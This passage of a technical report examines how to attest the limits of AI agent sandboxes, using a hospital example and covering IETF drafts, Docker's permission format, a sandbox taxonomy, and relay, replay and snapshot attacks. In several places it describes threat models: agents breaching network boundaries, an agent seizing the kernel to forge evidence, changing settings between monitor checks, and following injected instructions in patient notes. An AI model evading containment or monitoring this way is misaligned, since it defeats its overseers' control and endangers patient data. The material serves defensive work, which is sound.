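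Even the kernel checks can miss changes, because some Linux debugging features can redirect a kernel function without altering the tables that the monitor hashes. Thorough implementations would list every active redirection, and others must disclose that they don't. The draft doesn't cover attacks that change only data, such as setting a user's "is administrator" flag.

### Drafts that describe the agent or ask for access

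*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes claims about a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the data it may access during inference. Only the last of these claims describes a limit on the agent. Version 01, from February 2026, expires on 27 August.

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) focuses on what an agent can do. Its proposed claims cover the agent's functional, reasoning and operational capabilities, how these combine, and the policies that constrain them. But an agent's abilities can differ from what its sandbox lets it access. For example, an agent may be excellent at writing database queries while its sandbox has no route to a database. The abstract miscites EAT as RFC 9248 instead of RFC 9711, and the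 IETF lists the draft as no longer active.

A more recent draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), links signed records of an agent's actions to evidence about the platform. It would suit the hospital's log of who read which patient file. It covers what the agent did and on whose authority, but a sandbox claim has to cover what the agent could have done.

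Docker, the container software company, comes closest to describing a sandbox's limits. It had published version 3 of its Sandbox Kit Spec by late September 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* explains why the spec exists. A container image records an application's files and how to start it, but has no field for what the application may access. Whoever launches the image decides that separately, so pinning the image's hash fixes the software but not what it can access.

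Version 3 puts a list of requests inside the image. Each request has a type and a version and is for a resource such as a network host, a credential, a storage volume or a port. In Docker's example for the coding assistant Claude Code, the request for network access has the type `com.docker.sandbox/network-policy@1`. Network rules can specify methods and paths as well as hosts, and a rule that denies access overrides one that allows it. In one example, the rules let an agent propose changes to code on GitHub but not delete repositories.

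Only the host can grant permissions. It approves or refuses each request from the image, and if it refuses one that the image marks as required, the launch stops. An update can install automatically if it requests no broader permissions than before. Otherwise it has to wait for approval. Removing a deny rule counts as requesting broader permissions.

The specification has test suites for both images and the software that runs them. Docker's own product is the first to conform, and Docker still labels it Early Access. The company has promised to submit the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Docker is a paying member of the Agentic AI Foundation, so that foundation's enthusiasm is weak evidence that others will adopt the format.

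### Declared, enforced and attested permissions

Docker's format makes permissions much easier to review, but a signature on the image proves only who requested which permissions. A permission passes through several stages before the hospital can rely on it.

| Stage | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Declared | The image asks for access to one ward's records |
| Granted | The vendor's host approves the request |
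| Enforced | A gateway lets these requests through and blocks all others |
| Attested | Signed evidence tells the hospital which gateway is running and which rules it has loaded |

Mistakes can happen at each step. In the Anthropic incidents, the agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but nothing enforced that restriction. A host may also approve a request for one address while an old firewall rule allows access to the whole internet. An attestation that contained only the declared list would reveal neither mistake.

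The hospital then has to compare the attested rules with its own. A hash can only test whether two sets of rules are identical. If the attestation includes the rules themselves, the hospital can apply a more useful test:

access the loaded rules allow ⊆ access the hospital accepts

The gateway must allow nothing that the hospital forbids. A vendor that removed an unnecessary website from the allowed list would pass this check but fail a hash check. Docker's rule for updates works on the same principle. The comparison needs a common format for rules, including deny rules, because removing a deny rule widens access.

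Passing this test doesn't prove that the rules work, as the flaws in OpenAI's package service showed, so someone still has to test the gateway.

### How strong a limit is

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from March 2026, can be used to rate the limits a sandbox imposes. It is still at version 1.0 and awaiting community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: host isolation, computing resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets one score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it. Coder's chief executive explains the strength scale in TechRadar.

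| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An open network |
| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | The program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator can change it | A filter in separate software |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once applied | Linux's built-in restrictions on files and system calls |
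| 4 | The thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A sandbox with no network device |

The scores for E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, show why one overall grade would mislead. E2B scores 4 for isolation and 4 for files, but 2 for network and 1 for credentials, because it stores secrets in settings that the agent can read. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, so E2B falls short despite its strong isolation. The local version of Claude Code also falls short, with 3 for files, 3 for network and 1 for credentials. The tool nono scores 3 on all three and meets the threshold. According to the taxonomy, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

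That threshold looks too low for the most capable agents. Coder's chief executive estimated OpenAI's network boundary at 2, which would have met the threshold, but agents still got through the boundary. His estimate relied on public statements, and the taxonomy's own scores are similarly weak because nearly all of them come from product documentation. However, the project includes a probe that people can run in a real sandbox to check the scores.

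For combined products, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer, so adding a tool called Warden to E2B raises the credential score from 1 to 2. But the improvement is real only if someone also removes the readable secrets, because otherwise the agent can ignore Warden and read them. An attestation should describe the combined sandbox as it runs, rather than add up what each product can do.

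A limit's strength is separate from whether it is attested. Signed evidence might prove that a sandbox uses a proxy setting of strength 1, which the agent can ignore. The strength scale also suggests how often to collect evidence. An operator can change a limit of strength 2 at any time, so a measurement taken at launch soon becomes less useful. A limit of strength 3 lasts longer, but only while the kernel stays intact.

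### An illustrative set of claims for the hospital

Put together, these documents suggest seven things that an attestation of an agent sandbox should state.

| Claim | What it would state | Closest existing description |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation type | The kind of boundary and the agent's privilege level | MITRE's platform layer |
| Network policy | The default rule and each permitted host, method and path | Docker's network requests |
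| File access | What the agent can write and execute | The taxonomy's file layer |
| Credentials | Which secrets the agent can read, and what holds the others | Docker's credential proxy |
| Tools | What the agent can call and where each tool runs | The taxonomy's layer for control over actions |
| Enforcer identity | The hash and location of each component that applies a limit | MITRE's hash of the appraiser's configuration |
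| Permitted changes | What may change without a new approval | Docker's rule for updates |

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example has now added a gateway in a separate TEE and a supervisor at privilege level 0. Its claims might look like the following, with invented names and shortened hashes. No existing standard defines these claims.

```
{
  "covers": ["controller", "tools"],
  "isolation": {"type": "vm-in-tee", "agent_level": 2},
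  "network": {
    "default": "deny",
    "allow": ["GET records.hospital.example/ward-7/",
              "POST records.hospital.example/ward-7/drafts/",
              "POST model.provider.example/generate"]},
  "files": {"write": ["/work"], "execute": ["/app"]},
  "credentials": {"readable_by_agent": [], "held_by": "gateway"},
  "tools": {"read_record": "sandbox", "save_draft": "sandbox"},
  "enforcers": {
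    "gateway": {"hash": "4be1...", "location": "separate-tee"},
    "kernel": {"hash": "91d3...", "location": "level-2",
               "checked_by": "supervisor"},
    "supervisor": {"hash": "c07a...", "location": "level-0"}},
  "changes": {"files": ["/work"], "access": "narrower-only",
              "otherwise": "revoke"}
}
```

The first line lists which parts of the agent system the evidence covers. Model inference isn't among them, so the hospital can't infer anything about the model provider from a pass. The claims contain no strength scores, because scores are judgements and a vendor has a reason to rate itself generously. It is better for the attestation to name the mechanism and let the verifier score it.

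A failed check is much easier to investigate when the attestation includes the full network rules. In the earlier example, the hospital learned only that the hash of the network policy didn't match. With the full rules, it would have seen the extra website. But the vendor would have to reveal more about its systems, which it may resist if the rules list internal services.

The credentials entry follows Anthropic's reasoning that secrets kept out of a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or an inventive model. The gateway adds the hospital's credential to each approved request on its way out.

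The file and tool entries support each other. The agent can write to `/work` but can't execute programs there, which would remove much of the uncertainty about newly written code. This restriction works only because neither tool runs commands. If the agent could start Python from `/app`, it could use it to run a script from `/work`, and Linux might not treat the script as an executed program. A coding agent couldn't work under these rules. Its claims would have to allow new code, and its security would depend much more on the isolation and the gateway.

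The supervisor is needed because the kernel enforces the file rules at the same level where the agent might attack the kernel. The last entry specifies that the credential be revoked if the supervisor finds an unapproved change. Coder's chief executive criticises the taxonomy for having no layer for what happens after containment fails, and this entry would at least make it possible to check the first response.

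The hardware can support some of these claims much better than others. It can measure the gateway's software directly, and software in the gateway can report the loaded rules. The empty list of readable credentials is harder to establish. A measured image may contain no secrets, but a member of staff could paste a password into a patient's notes, where the agent would read it. The tools entry may also be incomplete. If the model provider runs a web-search tool on its own servers, the agent could use it through the one connection to the provider that the gateway has to allow.

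## Tying the proof to the right machine, connection and moment

An attestation can be accurate, complete and correctly signed, and still mislead the hospital. It may be a week old. It may describe a healthy sandbox while the agent runs on another machine with no sandbox. Or someone may have changed the sandbox a second after it produced the evidence. The hospital has to tie the evidence to the connection the agent is using and to the moment when the agent acts, because more detailed claims don't solve any of these problems.

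### Replay and relay

In a replay attack, the attacker sends evidence recorded earlier. Suppose the vendor's agent runs on an unprotected machine, which answers the records service with old evidence from a healthy sandbox. The verifier should reject this evidence because it contains an old nonce instead of the new one.

This defence works only if the verifier compares the two numbers. Sokolov ran test evidence through Veraison, an open-source verifier, and found that its unmodified scheme for TPMs checked the signature and the measurements but never the nonce. Old evidence could have passed, although Sokolov did not submit any. The scheme is a community reference rather than a production service. Still, a verifier with this gap returns correct results until somebody replays old evidence, so a standard's conformance tests should include a replayed message.

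A relay attack gets past the nonce by using a healthy sandbox as a live source of evidence:

1. The unprotected machine connects to the records service and asks for a credential.
2. The service sends a fresh nonce.
3. The machine poses as the hospital and passes the nonce to a healthy sandbox.
4. The sandbox returns signed evidence that contains the nonce.
5. The machine forwards the evidence to the service.
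6. The verifier approves it, and the service issues the credential to the unprotected machine.

Nobody has forged anything here. The evidence is genuine and only seconds old, but nothing in it identifies the connection on which it arrived.

### Putting the connection's key in the evidence

Connections like this one normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on fresh encryption keys. A side that needs to prove its identity also presents a public key and signs the exchange with the matching private key.

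The usual defence against relay, which Spina and colleagues call attested transport binding, adds a hash of that public key to the evidence:

evidence = signed (measurements, nonce, hash of the connection's public key)

The receiver accepts the evidence only if both of these hold:

nonce in the evidence = nonce the receiver's side issued

key hash in the evidence = hash of the key presented on this connection

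In the relay attack, the healthy sandbox commits to its own key, but the unprotected machine opened the connection with a different one, so the second comparison fails. The unprotected machine can't present the sandbox's key instead, because it doesn't have the private key needed to sign the handshake.

Spina and colleagues assign this check to the client because they mainly consider a user connecting to an attested server. In the hospital case, the sandbox opens the connection, so the records service has to do the check. The sandbox also has to present its own key, which TLS doesn't normally require of clients.

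The defence depends on where the private key is kept. Spina and colleagues require vendors to disclose how they protect it, but don't prescribe a method. That seems too lenient for agent sandboxes, because an agent that took over the kernel could copy a key out of ordinary memory, and a machine outside the sandbox could then use the key together with relayed evidence. The agent might not need to steal the key, because software inside the virtual machine supplies the field that holds the key hash. An agent in control of the kernel could therefore have the processor sign a commitment to an outsider's key. A gateway in a separate TEE, as in the hospital design, avoids both problems because the agent never shares a kernel with the connection's key.

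*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) compares designs by what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. It proposes a system called TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to state that exists only for the current connection and checks the service's identity separately.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Designs also differ in when they produce and check the evidence.

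| Timing | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | No extra exchange of messages | Not fresh for each connection, and shows nothing about the running state |
| During the handshake | Bad evidence stops the connection before any data flows | Needs changes to TLS, and researchers have found attacks on several designs |
| After the handshake | Leaves the handshake alone, and can be repeated later | Adds delay, and the application has to wait for the result |

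Researchers have examined some of these designs with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, the attacker can read, block and alter every message but can't break the cryptography. ProVerif can find errors in a protocol's logic, but not bugs in the code that implements it.

*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) analysed version 8 of an IETF draft that added attestation to TLS. It found that if the host is hostile, as confidential computing assumes, the draft breaks server authentication, so a client can no longer be sure which server it has reached.

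*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a later conference paper by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), explains why. The IETF draft and Intel's RA-TLS both send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate, and sign the handshake with a temporary key. The evidence shows that the key belongs to a machine in an approved state, but does not identify which one. An attacker can therefore divert the client to a different server whose evidence also passes. That server may be in the same data centre or a different one (Sardar, 2025).

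Attestation can't replace authentication here, just as it can't for the two hospitals whose vendor runs identical sandboxes. The remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation to it. In *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) also want the evidence to include the identifier the infrastructure provider gave the machine.

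Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports that researchers told the IETF in January 2026 that all current implementations of attestation during the handshake were vulnerable to relay attacks, including Meta's Private Processing and Cocos AI's own product. This is a second-hand account of the proofs, but a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. The results also contradicted researcher Sardar's own earlier expectation that attestation during the handshake would offer high security with little delay.

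Anjuna, another vendor, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is a fair reading, since the analyses modelled protocols, but a hospital that bought one of the affected products would still have been exposed.

### What the IETF's SEAT group has decided

The IETF working group on this problem is SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The group doesn't appear to have chosen a protocol yet.

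In one candidate, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues' *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026), the two sides first complete a normal handshake. The attester then sends its evidence in an exported authenticator, an existing TLS mechanism for proving, over an open connection, that one side holds another certificate's key. Usama and Tiru (2026), who co-wrote the draft, asked the group in March to consider adopting it, but the IETF still lists version 05 as an individual draft. A competing draft by Sheffer and others (2026) adds attestation to TLS itself through extensions. Another IETF draft, from July 2026, collects participants' opinions on timing to build a consensus, which suggests that the group didn't have one.

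The proof for attestation after the handshake is also less settled than MITRE's draft suggests. Spina and colleagues state that researchers have proved this approach secure against relay, but the title of the analysis they cite refers only to protocols that attest during the handshake. In the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, published on the IETF's *SEAT* pages, Sardar called the analysis of attestation after the handshake work in progress. Its authors were still polishing it the following March. The design may well be secure, but a standard shouldn't rely on the proof until outsiders can check it.

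At the November meeting, Paul Wouters said that an application might start using the connection before the attestation result arrives, and that he couldn't see formal analysis solving this. Mihalcea and colleagues would have the application, or a layer of software beneath it, block everything except attestation messages. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) defines messages for this exchange that need no change to TLS.

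The records service already avoids much of this, because it issues no credential until the result arrives. Waiting also protects it against a downgrade attack, in which someone tampers with the opening messages so that two parties that both support attestation connect without it. But if the hospital sent patients' notes to the sandbox as soon as the connection opened, a failed result would arrive too late to protect them.

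### Load balancers that open the connection

Many services put a load balancer in front of their machines to distribute incoming connections. Some balancers terminate TLS, which means they complete the handshake themselves, read the request and open a second connection to the machine behind them. The client then sees the balancer's key, while the evidence contains the attested machine's key, so the check fails even though nobody is attacking. Web firewalls and content delivery networks often cause the same problem. Spina and colleagues think it affects most real deployments, and they describe several alternatives.

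| Alternative | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Use a balancer that forwards connections without opening them | It can't route by web address, inspect headers or filter requests |
| Set up a second encrypted channel inside the first, and commit to its key | Both ends need extra software, and no standard exists yet |
| Attest the balancer too, and link it to the machine behind it | The client has to trust the balancer to work correctly |

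The first alternative seems best where possible, since it keeps the ordinary check intact. But it won't suit the gateway in the hospital design, which has to open each request to add the hospital's credential. In that design, the evidence has to commit to the gateway's key, and the gateway has to run the same check on the sandbox behind it. Otherwise the vendor could connect an agent with no sandbox to a genuine gateway, and the hospital would see nothing wrong.

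A balancer on the hospital's own side is easier to deal with. The hospital already trusts it, so the balancer can check the evidence and pass the result to the records service.

### How many calls fit between two checks

Even evidence from the right machine goes out of date. Spina and colleagues recommend withdrawing trust after two intervals without a report. Their default interval is 60 seconds, so an agent that makes five calls a second could make 600 calls after its last good report, enough to read every record on a hospital ward many times over.

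Silence is only one possible delay. The figures below also assume five calls a second and ignore the time needed to process a report.

| Situation | Longest delay | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the sandbox just after a check, and the next check finds it | 60 seconds | 300 |
| The sandbox stops reporting | 120 seconds | 600 |
| The hospital can't revoke a credential that lasts three intervals | 180 seconds | 900 |
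| The hospital can't revoke a ten-minute credential | 600 seconds | 3,000 |

Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last no longer than two or three intervals. The ten-minute credential in the hospital example lasts much longer than that, so the hospital would need a shorter-lived one or a reliable way to revoke it.

Checking every ten seconds would reduce the 600 calls to 100, but it would use more processing power, and a twenty-second network fault would cut off a healthy agent. A limit on the number of calls per credential may be more useful, because it still works if the agent speeds up.

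TLS can add another delay, because two machines that have connected before can resume their session and skip part of the handshake, which leaves the client relying on the original evidence. Spina and colleagues suggest switching resumption off, limiting it to one attestation interval, or asking for the current status before sending data. They also rule out "early data", which a client sends before the handshake finishes, because an attacker can record and resend it.

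An agent that knew the schedule of regular checks could also change a setting, use it and change it back before the next check. Comparing current settings would not reveal the change, but an append-only record, like the one a TPM keeps, would still show any new program that was measured.

Under MITRE's draft, a relying party should be able to request an immediate check that collects the same evidence and applies the same rules. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that must supply fresh evidence before a remote service allows a high-privilege action. They point out that an agent's model, tools and prompt template can change without the program changing, and usually change more often than the platform does. The hospital could accept a minute-old result for reading one record but require a new one before a bulk export.

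### Suppressed reports

In MITRE's design, a component called the publisher sends the results to relying parties. An attacker who controlled it could hide a failure or resend an old passing result. Spina and colleagues give each report a higher number than the last, so the receiver can reject old ones. The receiver also runs its own timer and withdraws trust if no signed report arrives, so an attacker can't hide a failure just by switching the publisher off.

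A false new report is harder to rule out, because the publisher signs the status reports with its own key. Spina and colleagues argue that the publisher can't forge evidence because it doesn't have the TEE's signing key. However, a hospital that checked only the publisher's signature could still accept a false pass, so it should also check the signed result the report is based on.

They also propose a public, append-only log so that anyone could compare the publisher's reports with the original results. This would work only if the results reached the log without going through the publisher, and if someone compared the two.

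### Restarts, pauses and copies

A restart resets the report counter. Under MITRE's draft, it also ends all existing trust, and the machine has to pass a complete new attestation. This is sensible because the machine may have started with different software.

Snapshots are harder to handle. A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory and disk, which a platform can use to start new sandboxes quickly or return an agent to an earlier step. The snapshot may contain the connection's private key, unexpired credentials and the report counter. The rules for restarts are a useful guide, but pausing, copying and restoring a sandbox each cause a different problem.

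A paused sandbox may have no record of how much time has passed. If it resumes after an hour, it may present an old result as current, so the hospital has to use its own clock to judge the result's age.

Copying is more dangerous. The copy and the original have the same measurements, and if they hold the same key, each can answer a nonce and pass the key check. If both send reports, the report numbers will collide and the receiver will reject one. But a copy that uses the credential without sending reports could go unnoticed while the original keeps reporting.

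Restoring a sandbox from a snapshot brings back its old settings. Suppose the vendor removed a website from the network policy on Tuesday and restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday. Monday's policy will still pass unless somebody has deleted its reference value. The counter will also go backwards, which the receiver should detect, but only if it has stored the highest number it has seen.

TEEs make some of this harder, because a host can't simply read the encrypted memory and start a copy elsewhere. Platforms can still move a protected machine deliberately. When they do, Mihalcea and colleagues want the destination to attest that it can host the workload securely, and the source to attest that the workload is legitimate. Restoring a snapshot on another machine is much the same as moving it, with a delay between saving and restoring.

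The safest rule for a standard would be to treat every resume, copy and restore as a restart, with new keys, a new attestation and no old credentials. But software inside a snapshot may not detect a restore. The platform would have to signal the restore to the software, or the keys and credentials would have to stay outside the snapshot, for example in the gateway.

### Records of single inferences and actions

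Three individual IETF drafts propose tying evidence to a single event instead of a connection or a period of time. They cover different events, and none provides a way to show that an agent did the right thing.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each model output. The receipt contains hashes of the model's weights, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document, along with a time and a sequence number. The hospital's evidence doesn't cover model inference, and the receipt could fill that gap if the model ran inside a TEE. The hospital could then hash the request and response it holds and compare the results with the hashes in the receipt.

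Version 00 of the draft, which had an expiry date of 2 September 2026, doesn't require some important protections. The nonce is optional, and the draft recommends but doesn't require creating the signing key inside the TEE and including it in the attestation. On Amazon's Nitro platform, the time comes from the host's clock, which the host's operator might be able to change. Producing a receipt takes little computing time. Tsyrulnikov estimates about 37 microseconds of hashing and signing for a small request on one Amazon server, not counting the collection of new hardware evidence.

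Sokolov's action evidence packages are signed records that include hashes of the authority for the action, the action itself, the outcome and the platform's evidence. In Sokolov's example, a person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount. The service that receives the payment instruction can check the supplier, the amount and whether someone has already used the same action number.

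Sokolov tested only the platform side with Veraison, using a simulated TPM. The verifier accepted the expected state and rejected both a changed outcome and an altered signed message. The test supports the basic cryptographic link but did not cover the full package.

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) covers which agent is acting, and with which model and policy. The agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, it could prove that the hash of its configuration matches an approved value without revealing the configuration. A relying party should be able to demand a fresh attestation for each decision, with a mandatory nonce and a recommended time window of at most 300 seconds.

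In Damodaran's prototype, generating a proof took about 187 milliseconds. At five calls a second, generating proofs one at a time would take up about 0.94 seconds of every second. The figures are preliminary, but they suggest reserving these proofs for risky actions. Damodaran also acknowledges that the protocol doesn't detect model weights replaced or retrained after enrolment, which is a serious limitation for a protocol meant to show that an agent is running an approved model.

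Damodaran also excludes changes in behaviour caused by malicious instructions in a prompt. An agent could pass every identity check just after reading a patient's note containing instructions to send the ward's records elsewhere. Tsyrulnikov's receipt has a similar limit, because the correct model can still give a harmful answer.

A signed action record is also still the agent system's own account. Sokolov says that linking it to an attested platform doesn't verify the outcome it reports. If the agent is recorded as saving a discharge summary, the hospital has to check its own database to see whether it did. Records can also be missing. Linking each record to the previous one exposes a deletion in the middle of the chain, but the agent's operator could remove records from the end or show different chains to different people.

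The records service can check some of this directly by comparing the agent's account with its own log of which files it released and to which connection. It can't observe what happened to the data afterwards.

It also has to check that all the evidence concerns the same request. *Session-Bound Agent Identity*, an IETF draft from July 2026, uses the term "context diversion" for cases where every check passes but the combined result is about the wrong session, task or platform. For instance, the vendor's agent might present a valid login, a healthy sandbox and a genuine authorisation that a doctor gave for a different patient.

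## Making attestations from different vendors comparable

The hospital has so far dealt with one vendor, whose sandbox runs on AMD processors. Suppose it buys a second agent, which books follow-up appointments, from a company that uses Intel processors. Both agents need patient records, and the hospital wants to hold both companies to one policy. But the two companies' evidence will have different signatures and measurements, and probably different names for the same limits. Putting the evidence into one format solves only part of the problem.

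### Four levels of agreement

Two attestations can match in their envelope, the meaning of their claims, their reference values and the judgement a verifier reaches, but a match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the next.

| Level | What the vendors share | How their attestations can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A signed format, such as EAT | One token describes the network and the other leaves it out |
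| Claim meanings | A definition of each claim and its values | Both report that the gateway "matches", but against different hashes |
| Reference values | The expected hash of each approved component | One verifier accepts year-old firmware and the other rejects it |
| Judgement | The rules that turn evidence into a verdict | The verdicts agree, but the rules may be too weak for the agent |

The same claim can mean different things in two valid EATs. If two vendors both send `"network": "restricted"`, one might mean that the sandbox accepts no incoming connections, and the other that it can reach only three addresses.

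The IETF's draft Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which reached version 10 in March 2026, defines a format for reference values. A common format would let one verifier load expected hashes from both vendors. It wouldn't settle who may publish those hashes, so each vendor could still approve its own software.

### What AMD, Intel and NVIDIA evidence contains

The differences start in the hardware. The table covers the two processors in the hospital example and NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which matter if a vendor also runs the model itself.

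| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signature | A key specific to the chip and its firmware version | Intel's Quoting Enclave, a protected program on the same machine | The GPU's hardware key, or NVIDIA's online attestation service |
| End of the signing chain | AMD's root key | Intel's root certificate | NVIDIA's root certificate, or the service's key |
| Main content | One hash of the virtual machine's initial state | A hash of the initial state, plus four registers that software can extend later | GPU model, firmware and driver versions, and whether memory protection is on |

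AMD and Intel calculate the launch hash differently, so the same virtual machine produces a different hash on each platform. The hospital's policy therefore needs a separate approved hash for each, and someone has to vouch that both belong to the same software.

Intel's extra registers work like those in a TPM and can record programs that load after the sandbox launches. An AMD sandbox needs additional software to do this, such as a virtual TPM at a higher privilege level. Intel's registers are useful only if the vendor's software measures new programs into them, so having them doesn't by itself make a sandbox safer.

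The GPU's report describes the GPU and its settings, and doesn't identify the agent's software. It also needs a link to the processor's evidence, or a vendor could pair its own machine with a healthy GPU somewhere else. Spina and colleagues make this link through the nonce. The verifier must be able to calculate the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's nonce, for example:

GPU nonce = function of (hash of the connection's public key, verifier's challenge)

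A report from an unrelated GPU would contain the wrong number. This part of the draft is guidance because GPU attestation still varies between manufacturers.

### Translating evidence into a common result

A verifier can handle these differences so that the hospital doesn't have to. It checks each signature against the right manufacturer's chain, compares the measurements with that platform's reference values, and reports its conclusions in common terms. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), an IETF draft by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2023), defines eight such terms.

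| Claim | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|
| `hardware` | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and free of known flaws |
| `instance-identity` | Whether it recognises this particular machine |
| `executables` | Which programs and scripts are in memory |
| `configuration` | Whether the settings expose known weaknesses |
| `file-system` | Whether selected folders contain unrecognised files |
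| `runtime-opaque` | Whether the host can read the machine's memory |
| `storage-opaque` | Whether secrets on disk are encrypted |
| `sourced-data` | Whether incoming data comes from attested systems |

Each claim has a number in one of four tiers. Values from 2 to 31 are "affirming", 32 to 95 are a "warning", and 96 to 127 are "contraindicated", which means the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in that respect. Zero means the verifier makes no claim. If several values apply, the verifier must report one from the worst tier. Negative numbers cover non-standard reasons and verifier malfunctions.

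These definitions date from August 2023. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) issued version 10 of the draft in May 2026, set to expire on 19 November. A companion document from the same month still uses these tiers and claims.

None of the eight covers which addresses an agent can contact or which passwords it can read. A verifier could rate the configuration as "known and approved", but the hospital would have to ask who approved it. `runtime-opaque` concerns protecting the agent from its host, which is the opposite of containment.

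Voit and colleagues deliberately kept the list short. With dozens of similar claims, verifiers would each support a different selection, and every relying party would have to reconcile them. This is a good reason not to add every sandbox setting to the general list, but the hospital can't decide without knowing the network limits. A small separate profile for agent sandboxes seems the best compromise.

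The companion document, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), defines a message format called EAR for sending these judgements. An EAR must include its profile, time of issue, the verifier's identity and a status for each part of the machine that the verifier appraised. The nonce, expiry time and identifier of the verifier's policy are optional, but a profile for agent sandboxes should require all three.

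The status can be no better than the worst claim in the message, but a missing claim doesn't lower it. One of the draft's examples covers an Arm machine with two parts, the platform and the workload running on it. The workload's status is "affirming", although the verifier has judged only its identity and makes no claim about its software. Fossati and colleagues explain that the platform's verifier may not know the workload's reference values, and they leave the relying party to complete the appraisal. A hospital that read only the status would admit an agent whose software nobody had checked.

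Extensions carry a similar risk. EAR allows additional claims, but a receiver must ignore any it doesn't understand. If the verifier reported an open network only in a new sandbox claim, older software at the hospital would skip the warning and read only the status. The verifier should therefore lower the status as well, which the format permits.

The format is also immature. The security section of version 04, which expires on 27 November 2026, contains only a "TODO". The draft lists three software libraries, all from the Veraison project and at alpha or pre-alpha stage. They show that the format can be implemented, but not that independent teams would interpret it the same way.

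### Two vendors under one policy

The hospital's policy for both agents might be:

admit only if `hardware` = 2, `executables` = 2, the loaded network rules allow nothing the hospital forbids, and the agent can read no credentials

| Requirement | AMD vendor | Intel vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine hardware | Report with a valid AMD signature | Quote with a valid Intel signature |
| Approved software at launch | Match with the AMD reference value | Match with the Intel reference values |
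| Approved software since launch | Passing verdict from the supervisor | No evidence |
| Network and credentials | Rules and credential list from the gateway | Rules and credential list from the gateway |

For the Intel vendor, the verifier might return the result below. The names under `ear_verifier_claims` are invented, because no standard defines them yet.

```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
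  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363660,
  "eat_nonce": "q7Xc2LmP0vTz9KdA",
  "ear_verifier_id": {"developer": "https://verifier.example",
                      "build": "3.1"},
  "submods": {"appointments-sandbox": {
    "ear_status": "affirming",
    "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
      "hardware": 2, "executables": 3, "runtime-opaque": 2},
    "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": ["https://verifier.example/agents/4"],
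    "ear_verifier_claims": {
      "platform": "intel-tdx",
      "network_within_policy": true,
      "credentials_readable_by_agent": 0,
      "monitor_outranks_agent": false}}}
}
```

The hospital refuses the request even though the status is "affirming". In AR4SI, an `executables` value of 2 means that only approved software has loaded during and after start-up, while a value of 3 means this only for start-up. Both values are in the affirming tier, so a policy that checked only the tier would not distinguish the two vendors. The Intel vendor could get a 2 by measuring new programs into the spare registers and giving the verifier a list of approved ones.

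The last claim in the example replaces AMD terminology. The earlier claims for the discharge-summary agent placed it at privilege level 2 and its supervisor at level 0, but those numbers have no fixed meaning on an Intel machine. The hospital needs to know whether the monitor has more privilege than any kernel the agent might take over. A common claim should state that relationship, and each platform's verifier should work out whether it holds.

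The result also includes the processor type. Voit and colleagues point out that relying parties don't have to treat different kinds of TEE as equivalent. If researchers broke one manufacturer's protections, the hospital would want to tighten its policy for that hardware while still accepting the other vendor's.

AR4SI doesn't require a verifier to prove or explain how it reached a claim, so "affirming" from two verifiers could reflect different standards. Using one verifier for both vendors would also avoid this problem. If each vendor insists on its own, the hospital should at least require both verifiers to apply the same published policy and state the policy's identifier.

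### Whose service checks the signature

Two relying parties can also disagree about the same evidence because they trust different companies. Spina and colleagues divide trust anchors into three types according to who stands between the hardware and the relying party.

| Type | Path to the relying party | What the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A, silicon-rooted | A certificate chain straight to the hardware manufacturer's root | The manufacturer's keys |
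| B, provider-mediated | A credential or signed token from the cloud company | The manufacturer's keys and the cloud company |
| C, vendor-service-mediated | A token from an online service that the manufacturer runs | The manufacturer's keys and its running service |

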